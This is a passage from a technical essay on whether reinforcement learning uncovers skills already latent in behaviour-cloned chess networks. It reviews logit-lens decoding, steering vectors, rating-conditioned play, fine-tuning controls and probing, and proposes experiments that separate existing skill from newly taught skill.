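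A skill that greedy play hides can still show up in the earlier tests. Because the clone gave that move a 5.8% probability, fifty draws would include it about 95% of the time. Decoding explains why the clone ranked the move too low, and it is most useful when the final probability is too small for sampling to find the move.

A move can also rank first in a middle layer by luck. The lens gives a separate policy for each layer, so the clone in effect gets many attempts, and if a position has only three tempting moves, each may rank first at some layer. To control for this, the tester can count how often other checks and captures in the same positions rise to first place and then drop. The look-ahead results make luck an unlikely explanation for the whole set, but it could still explain individual puzzles.

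### Did the teacher want the safer move?

A clone might suppress a good move because the recorded player would not have made it. Sandmann and colleagues tested this by running the search that produces Leela's training data on the overridden puzzles. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its visits to the right move, so a perfect clone would have played it. The clone's safe move was an error in imitation, probably carried over from ordinary positions where caution is right.

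Overall, the last layer helps much more than it hurts. Based on the tournament ratings, a policy read from the second-to-last layer would score only about 3% against the full network.

A clone of human play may suppress good moves for a different reason. Its training rewards it for matching the players in the recordings, so if most of them miss a sacrifice, the network should give that move a low probability even if it has found it. We can't assume that such clones hide as much skill as this one.

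Miłosz and colleagues conjecture that RL on game results can undo such overrides. Their policies mostly promoted moves the clone had nearly chosen, which fits the conjecture but would also fit a clone that had slightly misjudged two close moves. A tester could compare mistakes that RL corrected with mistakes it didn't, matched on the probability the clone gave the right move, and decode the clone's layers in both groups. If the right move had ranked first in an earlier layer much more often in the corrected group, undoing overrides would be the better explanation.

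In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found a similar bias in the network that Miłosz and colleagues started from. They approximated its layers with sparse features. Only a few of these are active at once, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as a square the enemy queen attacks. In one position, the network gave 35.8% to a pawn capture and only 28.8% to a mate in one. The researchers weakened features one at a time and traced the error to too much weight on defence around another pawn. This is a single case of a rare mistake, since the network finds 99.94% of mates in one.

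### Steering the network towards bolder play

If caution hides the right moves, reducing it should bring them back. Sandmann and colleagues measured caution with terms from an old version of Stockfish, such as the safety of a player's king and the threats against that player. For each term they calculated the average change

sum over moves m of π(m) × (value after m − value before m),

where π(m) is the probability of the move. They then found the direction in the activations that changes this average fastest, using positions from ordinary play, and added a vector in that direction to the activations in every position.

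The best vector was applied just before the last layer and made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. With it, the network played the right move in 71.7% of the 8,648 overridden puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised accuracy from 88.6% to 92.4%. The team chose the vector's strength on half of those puzzles and measured accuracy on the other half. Fifty random vectors tested the same way did much worse.

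The vector is the same in every position, so it can't contain the answer to any particular puzzle, and the network has to supply the move. But the results on the 10,000 puzzles are less specific to hidden solutions than the 71.7% figure suggests. With steering, the network solved 519 puzzles that it had previously failed, and failed 129 that it had solved before. Steering solved 62.4% of the failed puzzles that an earlier layer had solved, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. These figures imply that about 450 of the network's roughly 1,140 failures were in the first group and 690 in the second, and that nearly half of the 519 new solutions came from the second group.

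The logit lens may have missed solutions in that second group. The vector may also simply favour checks and sacrifices, which are correct unusually often in puzzles. An extra control could raise the probability of every check and capture equally in the clone's output. If the clone then solved nearly as many puzzles, the steering result would be weak evidence of hidden look-ahead.

### A skill vector for a clone of human play

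Karvonen made a steering vector by averaging his clone's activations separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak players, then subtracting one average from the other. He added a multiple of this vector to the activations during play. The clones played 5,000 games per setting against Stockfish at its lowest level, rated about 1300. Half of the tests began from the normal starting position and half after 20 random moves. The table gives the percentage score, with a draw counting as half a win.

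| Clone and start | No vector | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million parameters, normal | 69.6 | 72.3 | 11.9 |
| 25 million parameters, normal | 49.6 | 54.8 | 5.5 |
| 50 million parameters, random | 16.7 | 43.2 | 5.9 |
| 25 million parameters, random | 15.7 | 31.3 | 3.6 |

For the larger clone, the gain is about 23 Elo points from the normal starting position and 230 after random moves. Karvonen reports the best of several settings, so part of the smaller gain may be luck, but the larger one is far too big to be luck. The drop in performance when he subtracted the vector is weaker evidence of hidden skill, because almost any damage makes a network play worse.

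Karvonen suggests that the clone treats a game with 20 random moves as one between beginners, so it predicts a beginner's next move. His skill probe classified 99.4% of those games as low-skilled, which supports this. The clone could play better from these positions, but its task was to predict what such players would do.

If self-play from randomised positions had raised the clone's rating by 200 Elo points, most of the gain might have come from ceasing to imitate weak players. Comparing the RL-trained agent with the clone plus the vector would show how much. The tester should also try the clone without the vector at lower temperatures, since imitating stronger players may concentrate its choices, as lowering the temperature does.

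### Asking for stronger play

Some clones take the player's rating as an input, so a tester can ask for stronger play directly. Maia-3, a clone of human players on Lichess, turns a rating k into a mixture of two learned vectors:

γ × weak + (1 − γ) × strong, with γ = (5000 − k) / 5000.

A rating of 700 gives the weak vector a share of 86%, and a rating of 2500 gives each vector half. All the weights stay the same.

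In *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, Litman (2026) studied what this input changes inside a version with 23 million parameters. The network has eight layers, each with 16 attention heads that move information between squares. Litman removed each head's contribution in turn, measured how much a chosen move's score changed, and calculated the average depth of the heads that mattered, weighted by effect size.

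The chosen moves were forks that attack the king and queen together. As the rating rose from 700 to 2500, the average depth increased by 0.52 layers for pawn forks and by 0.88 for knight forks. It increased at every 100-point step for all four kinds of piece tested. For knight forks, the effects of two heads in later layers grew by a factor of four to eight, until they made up 30% of the total. The same weights can therefore contain computations that have almost no effect at one rating but are important at another.

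This doesn't yet show that a high rating reveals a hidden skill. The figures come from positions where the fork was the clone's first choice at every rating, including 700. Blunders also shifted, by 0.21 to 0.32 layers, even though they became less likely as the rating rose, so depth isn't a measure of good play. Litman's study also wasn't designed to measure how much stronger the clone becomes.

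A tester can check how probable the RL policy's new moves are in the clone at several rating settings. If a move has a probability of 0.1% at 1200 and 30% at 2400, RL from the 1200 setting may have recovered something the clone had already learned from strong players. The tester should also have the clone at 2400 play against the RL policy, with each side at its best temperature.

The rating has to stay within the range found in the recorded games. The formula accepts 4000, but no human games show how a player with that rating moves, so failure at that setting would be weak evidence that the clone lacks hidden skill.

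### Does brief training reveal a skill or teach it?

Fine-tuning the clone on a few solved examples can bring out skills even when nobody has found a vector or rating input that does. It is also the hardest of these methods to interpret, because the training may teach the clone a skill it didn't already have.

Training on puzzles can raise puzzle accuracy while making a network play worse. Miłosz and colleagues trained their puzzle-tuned network for 2,000 steps, leaving out all the puzzles in the two test sets. Its accuracy rose from 93.85% to 96.80% on puzzles and from 60.0% to 68.0% on the hard set, but it lost 258 Elo points. In 1,000 games against the clone, it won 169 and lost 730.

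Some of the puzzle gain may come from skill the clone already had. Most of the correct moves it missed had been its second choice, and in the smaller Leela network a single steering vector removed about a third of the puzzle failures without any training. But if the control used the same batch size as the RL runs, its 2,000 steps covered about two million examples, enough to teach many new patterns. The control's accuracy on unseen puzzles can't show whether the skill was old or new, because accuracy would improve either way.

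The steering results suggest how training on puzzles could weaken a network in whole games. Every puzzle contains a winning move, often a sacrifice, so a network could solve more puzzles by learning to play boldly in every position, but it would then lose more games. A tester could check for this by giving the tuned network quiet positions and counting its unsound sacrifices.

Limits on data and training help to separate old skill from new. The following design is a proposal, not an established test.

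1. Fine-tune separate copies of the clone on 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples of one skill, with a small fixed number of steps and the same learning rate.
2. Do the same with a comparison network that should lack the skill, such as a clone trained on recordings from which the tester removed it.
3. Fine-tune another copy on the same positions with wrong solutions.
4. Test all of them on new examples of the skill, on related skills that the training left out, and in whole games.

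If 100 examples raise the clone's success rate from 5% to 60% but the comparison network's only from 5% to 8%, the clone almost certainly had most of the skill already. If both networks improve slowly and reach 60% only after 10,000 examples, the training is probably teaching the skill. The copy trained on wrong solutions shows how much of the improvement comes from side effects, such as learning to play forcing moves.

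The number of examples matters because each one carries little information. Choosing one of 35 legal moves takes at most log₂ 35, or 5.1 bits, so the solutions to 100 positions contain at most about 510 bits, less than a line of text. That is enough to convey "consider sacrifices", but probably too little to teach a network to calculate them in thousands of different positions. This argument is not conclusive, because some useful new rules are short and the positions themselves also carry information. No particular number of examples separates revealing an existing skill from teaching a new one, so the whole learning curve is more informative than any one point on it.

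### Information the policy may not use

The main objection to probes is that a network can contain information that plays no part in its choices. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites work by Ravichander and colleagues in which probes accurately read properties that a language model did not need for its task. It also points out that a deterministic network's activations contain only information already in its input. In chess, this makes finding information in the activations almost useless as evidence. The position already determines the best move, so a large enough probe could learn to compute that move itself.

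Simple probes reduce this risk. A linear probe can't search through variations, so if it finds the right move, the network must have done most of the computation. But *Before the Choice* notes that simplicity isn't a sufficient safeguard. A probe can also memorise its training examples. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a control in which Hewitt and Liang give a probe meaningless labels that it can learn only by memorising. If the probe also does well on those labels, its success on the real ones is little evidence about the network. Memorising is less of a worry in chess if the test positions are new.

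The random-network control tests whether the network's training mattered. The gap between 92% and 15% in the look-ahead study clearly shows that it did, but doesn't show that the policy uses the information the probe reads.

Only an intervention can show whether the clone uses the information a probe finds. Karvonen deleted a piece from his clone's internal board by subtracting the probe's vector for it, and left the written moves unchanged. The share of the clone's moves that were legal on a board without that piece rose from 40.5% to 92.0%, so the clone was using the information the probe had found. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) similarly removes a property from the activations and measures whether behaviour changes.

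Interventions need controls too, because changing activations can break a network for unrelated reasons. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compared methods for removing three language properties from a network's activations. With an older method, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases. This didn't happen with either of two more precise methods.

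An intervention that improves the clone's play is more useful for judging RL than one that damages it, because improvement shows that the clone could have played better with the weights it had. Damage shows only that the clone uses some information, and a network can use information without playing better as a result. In the overridden puzzles, look-ahead raised the right move's probability, but the network still played a different move.

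### Why a failed search proves little

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says a probe's accuracy may be low because the information is absent or because the probe is too weak to read it. The tester may also have looked for the information in the wrong form. Karvonen recounts that Li and colleagues needed non-linear probes to read the board from a network trained on Othello. Nanda and colleagues later succeeded with linear probes, because the network recorded whether a disc belonged to the player to move or to the opponent, not whether it was black or white.

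The choice of layer can matter just as much. When Karvonen deleted pieces from the smaller clone's internal board one layer at a time, the moves fitted the altered board 7.7% of the time at the first layer, 85.5% at the fifth and 42.5% at the eighth. A tester who tried only the first layer would have concluded that the method didn't work. Litman notes that the logit lens can also miss information, because it detects only what is in a form the policy head can use.

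Interventions can fail for similar reasons. Jucys and colleagues removed the output of single attention heads in the Minecraft agent that OpenAI had trained with RL, and found that this changed the agent's actions only when it was uncertain. In front of a tree, the agent often attacks with a probability above 99.99%, so removing one head's output makes no visible difference, even if that head plays a role in chopping trees.

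Failed attempts at a task are easier to interpret than failed probes. If a clone fails all 1,024 independent attempts, its success rate is probably below 0.3%. A failed probe doesn't set a similar limit on hidden skill, because nobody can list all the probes, layers and vectors that might have worked.

A null result on the clone means more if the same method succeeds on a network that has the skill, such as the RL policy. The tester can train a probe to read the plan from the RL policy's activations, then apply it unchanged to the clone. If it also works there, the clone already held the information in the same form. If it fails, the tester should train a new probe on the clone, since RL may have changed how the network stores the information. If the new probe also fails, and the first one reads the plan well in the RL policy, the plan is more likely to be new, although the clone may still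 hold it in a form that neither probe can read.
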